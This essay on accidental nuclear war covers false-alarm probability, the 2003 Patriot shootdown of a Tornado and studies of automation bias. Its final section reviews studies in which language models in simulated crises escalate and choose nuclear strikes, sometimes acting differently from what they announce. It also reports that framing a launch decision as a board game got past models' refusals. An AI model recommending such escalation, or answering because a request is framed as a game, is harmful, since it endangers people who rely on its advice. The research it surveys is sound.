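Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack in any ten-minute period is 1 in 10 million. A sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 period out of 100,000, or about once every two years. In a billion such periods, there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 1 per cent of alarms (99 out of 10,099) would therefore be real, even though the sensor is very good, because attacks are so much rarer than false alarms.

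A second sensor of the same quality changes this if it fails independently of the first. It would confirm 98 of the 99 detected attacks but only about one in 100,000 of the false alarms, so two alarms together would mean an attack about 99.9 per cent of the time. This is the reason to base a warning on both satellites and radars.

But suppose the second sensor shares the first one's fault half the time, for instance because both send their data through the same computer. It would confirm about 5,000 of the 10,000 false alarms, and only about 2 per cent of double alarms would be real attacks. In June 1980 the displays at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon both showed missiles, but a single chip had produced both warnings.

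The answer also depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm.

| Chance of attack before the alarm | After one alarm | Independent second sensor agrees | Second sensor with shared faults agrees | Independent second sensor shows nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 99.9% | 2% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | Over 99.99% | 66% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | Over 99.99% | 99.5% | 50% |

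The last row represents an extreme crisis. Someone who put the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000 for every ten minutes would put it at about 13 per cent for the whole day. After a single alarm, that person would think an attack 99 per cent likely. If the second sensor then showed nothing, which would be enough to dismiss the alarm on an ordinary day, they would still put the chance at about 50 per cent.

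Petrov may never have thought of his decision as a calculation, but he weighed the right things, and his reasons fit the formula closely. He believed a surprise attack was unlikely, which corresponds to a low *p*, and he distrusted the new satellites, which corresponds to a high *f*. He also expected an American attack to be massive, which affects *d* because a real attack would then seldom have produced the warning he saw.

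Some of these numbers can come from experience. Engineers can measure how well a satellite detects test launches, and the command posts can count false alarms. Four threat assessment conferences in eighteen months is a rate of about 1 in every 20,000 ten-minute periods. That is five times the invented rate, and using it would lower the first figure in the table from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

No such count exists for *p*, because nobody has a record of nuclear attacks from which to work out how often they happen, let alone how often they happen during a crisis over a particular country with particular leaders. An officer or a president has to estimate *p* from a general sense of the situation, and a programmer who automated the assessment would have to write an estimate into the software. This is the most exact example of Wiener's missing experience. Two sensible people could look at the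 same screen, agree about the sensors' entire record, and still disagree about whether an attack was almost certain or very unlikely.

The estimate of *p* is also most likely to change in a crisis, when a mistake would be most dangerous. Each side's precautions give the other a reason to raise its estimate, and a false alarm from a faulty chip is then more likely to be mistaken for an attack.

### A model of accidental war

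In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (2013), Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler tried to combine these uncertainties into an overall risk. They modelled a war that begins when one of the two countries mistakes a false alarm for an attack. Like RAND, they used fault trees, and they treated false alarms and crises as random events with a steady average rate.

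Their main inputs were the rate of serious false alarms, the frequency of crises between the two countries, and the chance that leaders would respond to a false alarm by launching. They drew on public information about warning systems and past incidents. They used ranges where they could not justify a single value, so their estimate of the yearly risk is also a range.

A simpler calculation shows how wide such a range can become. Suppose leaders would launch by mistake only during a crisis. The yearly rate of accidental war is then the number of serious false alarms per year, multiplied by the share of time spent in crisis and by the chance that leaders launch in response to a false alarm during a crisis. The values below are invented.

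| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Serious false alarms per year | 0.3 | 3 |
| Share of time spent in crisis | 1% | 5% |
| Chance that leaders launch on a false alarm in a crisis | 1% | 20% |
| Accidental wars per year | 0.00003 | 0.03 |
| Risk over 30 years | 0.09% | 59% |

None of the ranges is very wide, but together they produce yearly rates that differ by a factor of 1,000. Perfect records of false alarms would remove the uncertainty in the first row, but the rates would still differ by a factor of 100. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the chance that leaders would launch. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 offer no direct evidence about this, because none of them led to a conference that included the president.

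## How much a person decides when time is short and a machine advises

The least certain number in an estimate of the risk of accidental nuclear war is the chance that leaders would launch on a false alarm. Nobody has measured it, but researchers have studied related behaviour by putting people in the president's place in virtual reality and by testing how readily people change their minds on a machine's advice. In one well-documented wartime case, soldiers had about a minute to judge a computer's warning and killed two allied airmen.

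This evidence matters for the pledges of human control, because a person can have the authority to decide without exercising any judgement. To judge a warning, a president needs time to think and some information from a source other than the machine. He also needs to understand roughly how the machine produces its warnings and when it goes wrong. Finally, he must know that he can reject its advice, and the procedure must not treat doing so as a failure. People meet these conditions to different degrees. Stanislav Petrov had only minutes, but he knew that the satellites were unreliable, and he could report the alarm as false.

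### The Patriot battery in Kuwait

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, near the start of the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet as it descended towards an air base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the air force's inquiry, explains what the battery's crew saw and what they could check.

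The crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at them. The computer recognised such missiles by their flight path and other characteristics. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them.

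The battery then sent a radio query to the aircraft's "identification friend or foe" equipment, which should have replied automatically but did not. The inquiry concluded that the equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. This apparent confirmation of the computer's warning gave the crew little new information, because the computer had already counted the lack of a reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile.

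Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted identification code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, although a power failure in the aircraft might have stopped it from sending either code. Battalion headquarters had a wider picture of the airspace. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

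The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But the army trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and did not concentrate on teaching them to identify false alarms. The crew complied with the rules for self-defence. FlightGlobal quotes an American report that described them as newly trained, while the Ministry of Defence called them fully trained. Both descriptions can be true, but the British one is more worrying because more training of the same kind might only have made them fire sooner.

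A second Patriot shooting in 2003 killed Nathan White, an American navy pilot returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). The British defence minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that the loss of the Tornado had no single cause (Caplin, 2004). A working identification system would have prevented it, and a more suspicious Patriot crew might have. The crew had the authority to hold fire, but they had a minute to decide, no independent picture of the airspace and little preparation for a false alarm. Their doctrine also discouraged waiting, because a crew that waited for proof that a missile was real might die.

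The inquiry shows that a human decision to fire can add almost nothing to a computer's classification, even when everybody follows the rules. It examined only one failure, so it cannot show how often Patriot crews accept false warnings.

### Playing the president

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg's peace research institute built a virtual-reality exercise to study how people decide during a reported nuclear attack. They called it the Nuclear Biscuit, after the nickname for the card that carries the president's codes.

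Participants put on a headset and play the president. *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (D'Agostino, 2022) describes an alarm, an evacuation to a secure room and a clock counting down from 15 minutes. The attack will destroy any land-based missiles still in their silos when it lands. Advisers present three retaliatory strikes, which would kill between 5 and 45 million people according to *15 Minutes to Save the World*, a summary by Kütt's institute, IFSH. The advisers do not say whether a cyberattack or a technical fault might have caused the warning. The exercise ends when a military aide displays the codes needed to order a launch, and participants never learn what happened next.

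Weiner and Kütt collected their data between September and December 2021 from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. The Program on Science and Global Security, which worked with them, describes the research as one experiment and two controlled observations. Its project page does not give the number of participants.

ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, a copy of a Guardian report from December 2021, quotes Kütt as saying, "Most people picked an escalatory option and only very few decided not to respond." Weiner said participants felt they were deciding under uncertainty. The two researchers concluded that the results cast doubt on a basic assumption of American policy, that a president facing an incoming strike will weigh the consequences rationally.

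The choices alone are weak evidence for that conclusion. Someone who believes the warning and wants to use the missiles before they are destroyed might choose retaliation after careful thought. It would be more useful to know whether participants questioned the warning, considered waiting, or could explain afterwards what their strike was meant to achieve. Other researchers may be able to find out from *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025), a data deposit with transcripts of what participants did and of the interviews that followed, provided for release in December 2025.

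The setting also limits what the exercise can show, since the participants are students and policy professionals rather than presidents, and nobody dies if they choose badly. Blair's disarmament group, Global Zero, helped to develop and fund the exercise, and its purpose, according to the Guardian report, is to bring out how impossible the president's choices are. A scenario designed for that purpose may leave out help that a real president would have. But a headset cannot reproduce a real president's fear for his family and his own life.

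### The option nobody mentions

The list of three strikes may have influenced participants as much as the time pressure did. A president can always refuse to launch, but the list did not include that option.

Weiner tested the effect of such lists in a later survey experiment. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reported in 2025 that more people declined to launch when the list included that option than when it contained only strikes with different death tolls. Some of those who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths chose not to launch. Weiner inferred that these people had wanted to refuse but lacked the presence of mind to ask for an option that wasn't listed. They may instead have assumed that the survey required them to choose one of the listed answers. A president might feel freer to ask for another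 option, though perhaps not while on the phone with a general and with only a few minutes to decide.

Adding options can also make nuclear use more likely. The psychologist Paul Slovic, the former Strategic Command adviser Daniel Post and several colleagues asked people how they would end an imagined war with Iran. Some could either refuse to use nuclear weapons or order a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. Others had a third option, a strike that would kill two million. More people chose the less deadly strike when the worse one was also offered, including some who would otherwise have refused. This is the "decoy effect", which shops also use when they price a medium popcorn to make the large one look like a bargain.

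This scenario concerned the first use of nuclear weapons in a conventional war, so its percentages don't measure how people would respond to incoming missiles. But the results cast doubt on the idea that people bring fixed preferences to such a decision. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) concluded that there is no general human approach to nuclear weapons in war, and that much depends on context and the individual.

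If software narrowed the war plans to three, whoever wrote the software would influence the decision without having any authority over it. The president might read and understand the whole briefing and still choose a strike he would have rejected if he had been shown a different list.

### Who follows a machine's advice

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024). They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy.

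Participants first practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then did ten harder trials, in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and some of the aircraft's features were partly or wholly hidden. After most of their answers, a supposed team member recommended an identification, and they could keep their answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still in training, and whether its advice was correct.

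Horowitz and Kahn found that how often people changed their answers after AI advice depended on their background in AI, measured by knowledge, familiarity and experience. The probability of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with some and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, and that people learn when to doubt it as their knowledge grows.

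The curve is harder to interpret than it looks because a switch counts equally whether the advice was right or wrong. A high rate could therefore reflect sensible use of a good adviser. Only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so the top of the scale is also based on few people. Skill at the task mattered too, as people who had failed every practice trial switched after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores.

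Horowitz and Kahn defend the use of ordinary adults by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that nothing suggests these personnel would do it differently from other adults. But officers have years of training, know their equipment and answer to superiors for mistakes. Some of these differences should make officers more critical of a machine, while a doctrine like the Patriot crews' would make them less critical.

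In a later study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier trials, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of all trials with AI advice, and the civilians did so in 9 per cent. Among trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age, practice score and background in AI.

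The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when it was still in training, a difference that barely affected the civilians. It is sensible to rely more on a tested adviser, although the cadets had only a one-sentence description to go on.

The reason the cadets did better is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education and exposure to AI, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. Background in AI did not predict automation bias once they accounted for which group a person belonged to. The civilians took their survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the study. Cadets are also not yet officers, and few of them will ever judge a missile warning.

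Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The 45 per cent figure is doubtful because it rests on 516 cadet trials, which is about the number of all easier trials with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 trials × 44 per cent ≈ 519). The "rejections" therefore seem to include trials in which the AI advice matched the cadet's first answer, so the cadet had nothing to change.

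A machine's advice can prevent a disaster if people accept it at the right moment. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it.

Neither aircraft experiment tested what people do when a machine raises no alarm. Someone who relies on software to identify harmless signals may never look at one that it has wrongly labelled harmless.

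### What deference costs

The number of false alarms that get through can depend heavily on the operator. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a machine raises 100 false alarms and an attentive operator rejects 90 per cent of them, so 10 get through. If the operator comes to trust the machine and rejects only 30 per cent, 70 get through. Testing the machine alone would not reveal this sevenfold increase, because the machine is as accurate as before.

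Deference can also cancel out an improvement in the machine. Suppose it gives 100 false alarms and the operator rejects 90 per cent, so 10 pass. If engineers cut the false alarms to 20 but the operator now rejects only 30 per cent, 14 pass. At that rejection rate, false alarms would have to become more than seven times rarer for fewer than 10 to pass. The operator could well become more deferential, because people tend to trust a better machine more. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, in which people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied.

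Attentive operators are more suspicious, so they also reject more true warnings. Suppose an attentive operator rejects 20 per cent of true warnings and a deferential one 2 per cent. The table applies these rates to an air-defence battery under frequent attack and to a national warning system that almost never has a real attack to detect.

| | Battery under attack | National warning system |
|---|---|---|
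| False warnings | 50 | 1,000 |
| True warnings | 50 | 1 |
| False warnings accepted by the attentive operator | 5 | 100 |
| False warnings accepted by the deferential operator | 35 | 700 |
| True warnings rejected by the attentive operator, on average | 10 | 0.2 |
| True warnings rejected by the deferential operator, on average | 1 | 0.02 |

At the battery, deference means accepting 30 more false warnings and rejecting 9 fewer true ones. Deference is worthwhile there if missing a real missile is more than about 3.3 times as bad as firing at a friendly aircraft, which a commander might believe. In the national system, deference means accepting 600 more false warnings and prevents only 0.18 missed attacks, so it is worthwhile only if missing an attack is more than 3,300 times as bad as accepting a false warning.

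Accepting a warning does not necessarily lead to a launch. If it did, a country with submarines at sea would risk starting a nuclear war by mistake for little benefit, since it could still retaliate after missing a real warning. Habitually trusting the machine may therefore be defensible for a Patriot crew but very dangerous in a nuclear command post.

### Which remedies might work

Training changes how people treat a machine, but not always for the better. It taught the Patriot crews to trust their system, though it may have made the cadets more careful with theirs. Kahn and colleagues add that if an organisation's standard procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation, not with operator bias. A course on automation bias would do little for a crew whose commander expects them to fire at once.

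A screen that shows "60 per cent confident" may prompt more thought than one that shows only "missile", and the cadets' response to the adviser's testing record gives some reason to hope so. But Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A percentage for a nuclear attack would also look precise while depending on somebody's guess about how likely an attack was before the warning. It would be less misleading for the screen to show which sensors have detected something, which have not, and how often each has been wrong.

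Independent channels of information have the best record of catching false alarms. Data from other sensors exposed the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, and the inquiry thought that a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the Patriot crew recognise the Tornado. But more checks take time, and the channel has to actually be independent. People also must not treat silence on it as evidence of an attack, because a broken radio would be just as silent.

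Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, recommend printing "do not launch" and "pause and verify" in the president's briefing, on the same page and in the same format as the strikes. Weiner likewise wants the option not to launch to receive "equal visual and audio support". This would cost almost nothing and take no time away from the president. Any list of options will influence his choice. A defender of the present procedure might object that this one nudges him towards restraint, but a list made up only of strikes nudges him towards launching. The evidence comes from surveys, so nobody knows how large the effect would be on a president.

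Slovic and colleagues also recommend checklists, independent challenge and deliberate "friction" to slow the decision. Like Blair's checks on a first strike, these measures are best suited to decisions without a deadline. Post told NTI that the president should have to consult widely before any nuclear use that is not urgent. After a warning of incoming missiles, an adviser assigned to argue against launching could take up a minute or two of the president's seven. That might be the best use of the time, but there would not be enough time for a long checklist.

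### Rehearsing for an event nobody has met

Officers could practise rejecting false warnings during exercises. Instructors would insert these warnings without telling the crew, then record how many the crew rejected and how many true warnings it rejected by mistake.

Part of this practice would meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for real skill. Equipment faults have recognisable signs, such as erratic readings or displays that don't match, and the instructor can tell the crew at once what went wrong. Crews can also learn to ask the same few questions under pressure. They can get used to telling a superior that they do not believe the machine and, perhaps most usefully, they would learn that nobody punishes them for it.

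Crews cannot learn from practice what a real attack looks like, because their instructors do not know either. The instructors would have to invent one, and a crew trained to recognise it might dismiss a real attack that looked different. Crews also learn from exercises how likely an attack is. If half of the practice warnings are simulated attacks, crews will come to expect that about half of all warnings are real. In the earlier example with one good sensor, only about 1 per cent of alarms were real, and matching that would take 99 false alarms for every simulated attack. Crews might then reject every warning without looking. Instructors have to choose a mix between these extremes, with no experience of nuclear war to guide them.

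Rehearsal may also increase confidence faster than skill. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* lists overconfidence among the biases that affect nuclear deterrence, along with the "illusion of validity", the unfounded certainty Kahneman felt when judging officer candidates.

A president who took part in the Nuclear Biscuit simulation would learn how short 15 minutes is and might ask for a better briefing. Richard Burt, a former American arms negotiator, said of it, "You walk into that simulation and come out a changed person." But the exercise stops before any missile lands, so a participant who launched never finds out whether the warning was false.

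## How machines choose in simulated nuclear crises

Like a warning crew, a computer program cannot practise on a real nuclear attack. In the 1980s, computer scientists argued over whether anyone could trust software whose first real use would be in a nuclear war. Since 2024, researchers have put language models, the programs behind chatbots, in charge of simulated states and counted how often they choose nuclear weapons. The results range from almost never to almost always, and one model, GPT-5.2, has produced both extremes.

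### Software without a trial run

In 1983 President Reagan proposed to shoot down Soviet missiles in flight, a plan nicknamed "Star Wars". Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, argued that nobody could make its software trustworthy because nobody could test it in the conditions that matter. Large programs become reliable when people use them, find errors and correct them. This one would get its first realistic trial during a Soviet attack, which would be over before anyone could correct the errors. David Parnas had helped to develop the computer program for a navy attack aircraft and did not object to weapons work in general. He submitted the essays in the paper with his resignation from the Pentagon's advisory panel on the project's computing.

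In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987), Borning applied similar reasoning to warning and command systems already in use. Short warning times made computers indispensable to these systems, but nobody could test them in the kind of war they were designed for.

Other computer scientists disagreed. *Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft apparently by the artificial intelligence pioneer John McCarthy, argued that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex program. Supporters also pointed to the space programme, where programming errors had caused far fewer failures than hardware had. They expected engineers to test the parts of the system separately and simulate the rest.

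Verification shows that a program does what its specification requires, but not that the specification describes the attack that will come. The Thule radar, for example, could have met its specification and still mistaken the moon for missiles. Spaceflight is also an easier test, because engineers know the conditions in orbit and no enemy is trying to deceive the software. Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defence, wrote in Scientific American (1985) of an "ineradicable residue of uncertainty" about nuclear war, however good the equipment and training. Because of such limits, the Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* recommends keeping "unassurable technologies like AI" out of nuclear command altogether.

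A language model is especially hard to verify because it learns to produce text from an enormous amount of human writing, and no engineer writes the rules it would use to choose between a blockade and a missile strike. Researchers have no specification to check it against, so they have to run it and record what it does.

### Eight nations and one model

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) created eight fictional nations named after colours. In each game, a single model played all eight for 14 turns. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the training that teaches chatbots to follow instructions and avoid harm. The prompts told the models that their decisions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation. Each turn, the model wrote private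 reasoning for each nation and chose up to three actions for it from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers sorted the actions by severity and calculated an escalation score.

All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly, and most did so even when the game began without a conflict. The nations tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. Because one model played all eight nations, a nation inclined to arm faced seven others with the same inclination, which may have produced arms races that a mix of models would avoid. Rivera and colleagues also warned that their wording probably affected the results. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapts their design to more realistic conflict zones and uses it to study legal risk and moral harm.

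### Payne's nuclear superpowers

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set newer models against one another in simulated crises between two nuclear superpowers. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

On every turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose simultaneously from thirty options, which they saw only as verbal descriptions. Payne gave each option a hidden value, from −95 for complete surrender to 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Once a model chose a nuclear option, even a warning, there was a 5 to 15 per cent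 chance that an accident would turn it into something more extreme.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. This may be slightly too high, because he counts every action valued at 450 or more, including two that are threats rather than strikes. Claude reached that threshold in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Full strategic war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases accidents raised lesser choices by GPT-5.2 to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list.

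These rates are far above the 2 games in 26 that Pauly found among senior American players. But Payne had no human players, and his scoring rewarded escalation. Each action had a numerical value, and the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' values. A large enough lead won the game. Against a major conventional offensive, valued at 80, all-out conventional war (100) gives a gap of 20, while a limited nuclear strike (450) gives a gap of 370.

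Another rule made the first nuclear strike even more valuable. A threat against cities had a value of 850, but it counted as only 350 until someone used a nuclear weapon. Against the same offensive, the threat was therefore worth 270 before the first strike and 770 after it.

The models never saw these values, but they could see the territory change from turn to turn. Wiener's worry about the victory criterion applies directly here, because the game was designed so that a concession lost territory. The players of the RAND mathematicians' game were just as ready to use hydrogen bombs. But the scoring cannot fully explain the models' choices. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over alliances, neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons in the full forty turns of the game.

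### What a deadline changed

In Payne's simulations, GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. Nine games had only the general limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline after 12 to 20 turns. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of its games and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold in every game and won 75 per cent of them. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one setting may become dangerously aggressive in another.

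Payne acknowledges that the deadline may not be the whole cause, because the games with deadlines also had different scenarios. One briefing stated that the side that struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Another stated that the player's government faced the threat of destruction and that "all options must be considered". All three strategic wars happened in these two scenarios. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would show how much the deadline contributed.

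### One decision in four languages

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reduced the game to one decision. Two countries compete for a resource, and only the model's side has nuclear weapons. Nine rounds of escalation have already happened, and the model chooses a level of pressure from 0 to 10 for the last round. Level 10 is a nuclear launch, which destroys the opponent and wins the game with no risk of retaliation. The prompt does not mention civilians or ethics.

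Touchent tested nine models in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, with the model's side losing badly, level with its opponent or already winning. Each combination had 30 runs. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each of five models launched, first in English and then in Japanese.

| Model | Losing | Level | Already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 / 43 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
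| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 / 90 | 93 / 17 | 40 / 0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 53 / 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 93 | 100 / 97 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 / 93 | 83 / 93 | 100 / 87 |

The last column covers runs in which the model's side is about to win, so a launch gains almost nothing. GPT-5.2 still launched nearly every time. Claude Sonnet launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones.

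The language a model reasons in seems to matter more than the language of the question. When Touchent gave Claude Sonnet the English prompt for the winning position, it launched in 40 per cent of runs. With an added instruction to reason in English, which contained nothing about strategy, it launched in 93 per cent. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, it launched in 37 per cent.

Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on their victims. The Japanese responses often mentioned moral consequences and lost lives, which were not in the prompt. But none of them named Hiroshima or Nagasaki, and French also reduced Claude Sonnet's rate to zero in the winning position, though it raised Gemini Pro's from 53 to 100 per cent.

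### A benchmark without a winner

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 written scenarios with nothing to win. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, a company that has worked on military decision software for the US government.

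Half of the scenarios concern escalation, and the rest concern arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The escalation scenarios offer five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing which real country the model advised and adding sentences about the stakes. They gave each model every prompt five times, with the options in random order.

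Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States, a gap that may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. Sentences that raised the stakes and suggested a nuclear strike had less effect than the country being advised, adding at most 8 percentage points.

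The models' answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek switched between nuclear and non-nuclear options on 42 per cent of the prompts. Testing a model once can therefore be misleading. If a model recommends a nuclear option one time in five, a single run will miss this 80 per cent of the time, and five runs will miss it 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵).

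### The same model in different tests

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the nuclear studies from 2026, which makes it possible to compare the tests instead of the models.

| Test | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues, written scenarios | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent, one-sided final round | 93–100% of runs |

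The units differ, and a model has many chances to use a nuclear weapon in a single game. Payne's games with deadlines lasted eleven turns on average. A model with a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one in about 20 per cent of games of that length. The number of turns therefore explains only a small part of the difference between 2 and 100 per cent. Most of the difference must come from the rules, the briefings and the opponents, so a statement such as "GPT-5.2 is restrained" means little without the name of the test.

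### People as a standard

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how national security experts and models responded to the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest.

In this study, the models' aggressiveness depended on which model the researchers used and on whether it wrote out a discussion among the players or just stated what the team would do. Payne's summary, that models were significantly more aggressive than people, is therefore too simple. In the written discussions the players hardly responded to one another, and the models could not reproduce the effects of players' backgrounds and preferences. The game also had no nuclear options, as Jensen and colleagues point out, so it cannot show whether models are readier than experts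 to use nuclear weapons.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with business students in four simulations, including crises over Taiwan and the Arctic. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent, which was no better than chance. Each decision had three to six options, so random choice would have matched the students about 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

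Both the students and the models chose more severe actions as the simulations went on. Solopova and colleagues found that the models nevertheless explained their choices mainly in terms of stability and cooperation. A commander who read only the explanations might not notice the escalation.

Low agreement with people does not show that a model is wrong, because another group of students might have disagreed with the first just as often. Experts are a better standard than students for diplomacy before nuclear use, but nobody has the experience to say what an expert would do after it. Jensen and colleagues left out a human comparison partly because experts can disagree starkly and the comparison would have needed answers from a wide range of people. A model that matched the average expert would also repeat that expert's mistakes.

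### Playing a part

Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. His launch rates therefore describe how models play a game, and like a person's moves in a board game, they do not reveal a view on nuclear policy. The refusals are not very reassuring either, because if calling a strike a game is enough to get an answer, an official could get one by asking for help with a war game, perhaps without meaning to avoid a refusal.

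Payne's models played two leaders, one of whom the briefing described as unpredictable and "intuitive with bravado". Gemini repeated that phrase in its private reasoning and described its unpredictability as a tool. Payne compares its behaviour to Richard Nixon's "madman" strategy, but Gemini may have been partly following the briefing. However, all three models played both leaders, and Payne found that the differences between the models persisted whichever leader they played.

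The models' behaviour may also come from their training texts. These include strategy, history, fiction and survivors' accounts of single bombs, but no record of a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. Payne suggests that Cold War writing which treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable may have shaped his models' choices. Jensen and colleagues found traces of official policy in the answers they reviewed. A quarter of those advising China cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. A model can combine people's writing about nuclear war in new ways, but it has no better evidence than the writers had about how such a war would go. Playing against itself would not give it that evidence, for the reasons that applied to AlphaZero.

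The list of options also affects what models choose, as Weiner found with people. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Most of the alternatives the models gave combined listed options or attached conditions to them. Payne's and Touchent's models had to pick from the list, whereas a real adviser could ask for more information.

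### What cheap repetition can find

The best argument for simulation is that researchers can repeat it. They can run a model through 3,000 simulated crises quickly and without endangering anyone, but nobody could observe a real system such as Perimeter for long enough to gather comparable evidence. Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 answers, more than any group of officials could give. Researchers can also change one sentence and keep everything else the same, which is how Touchent found the effect of the reasoning language.

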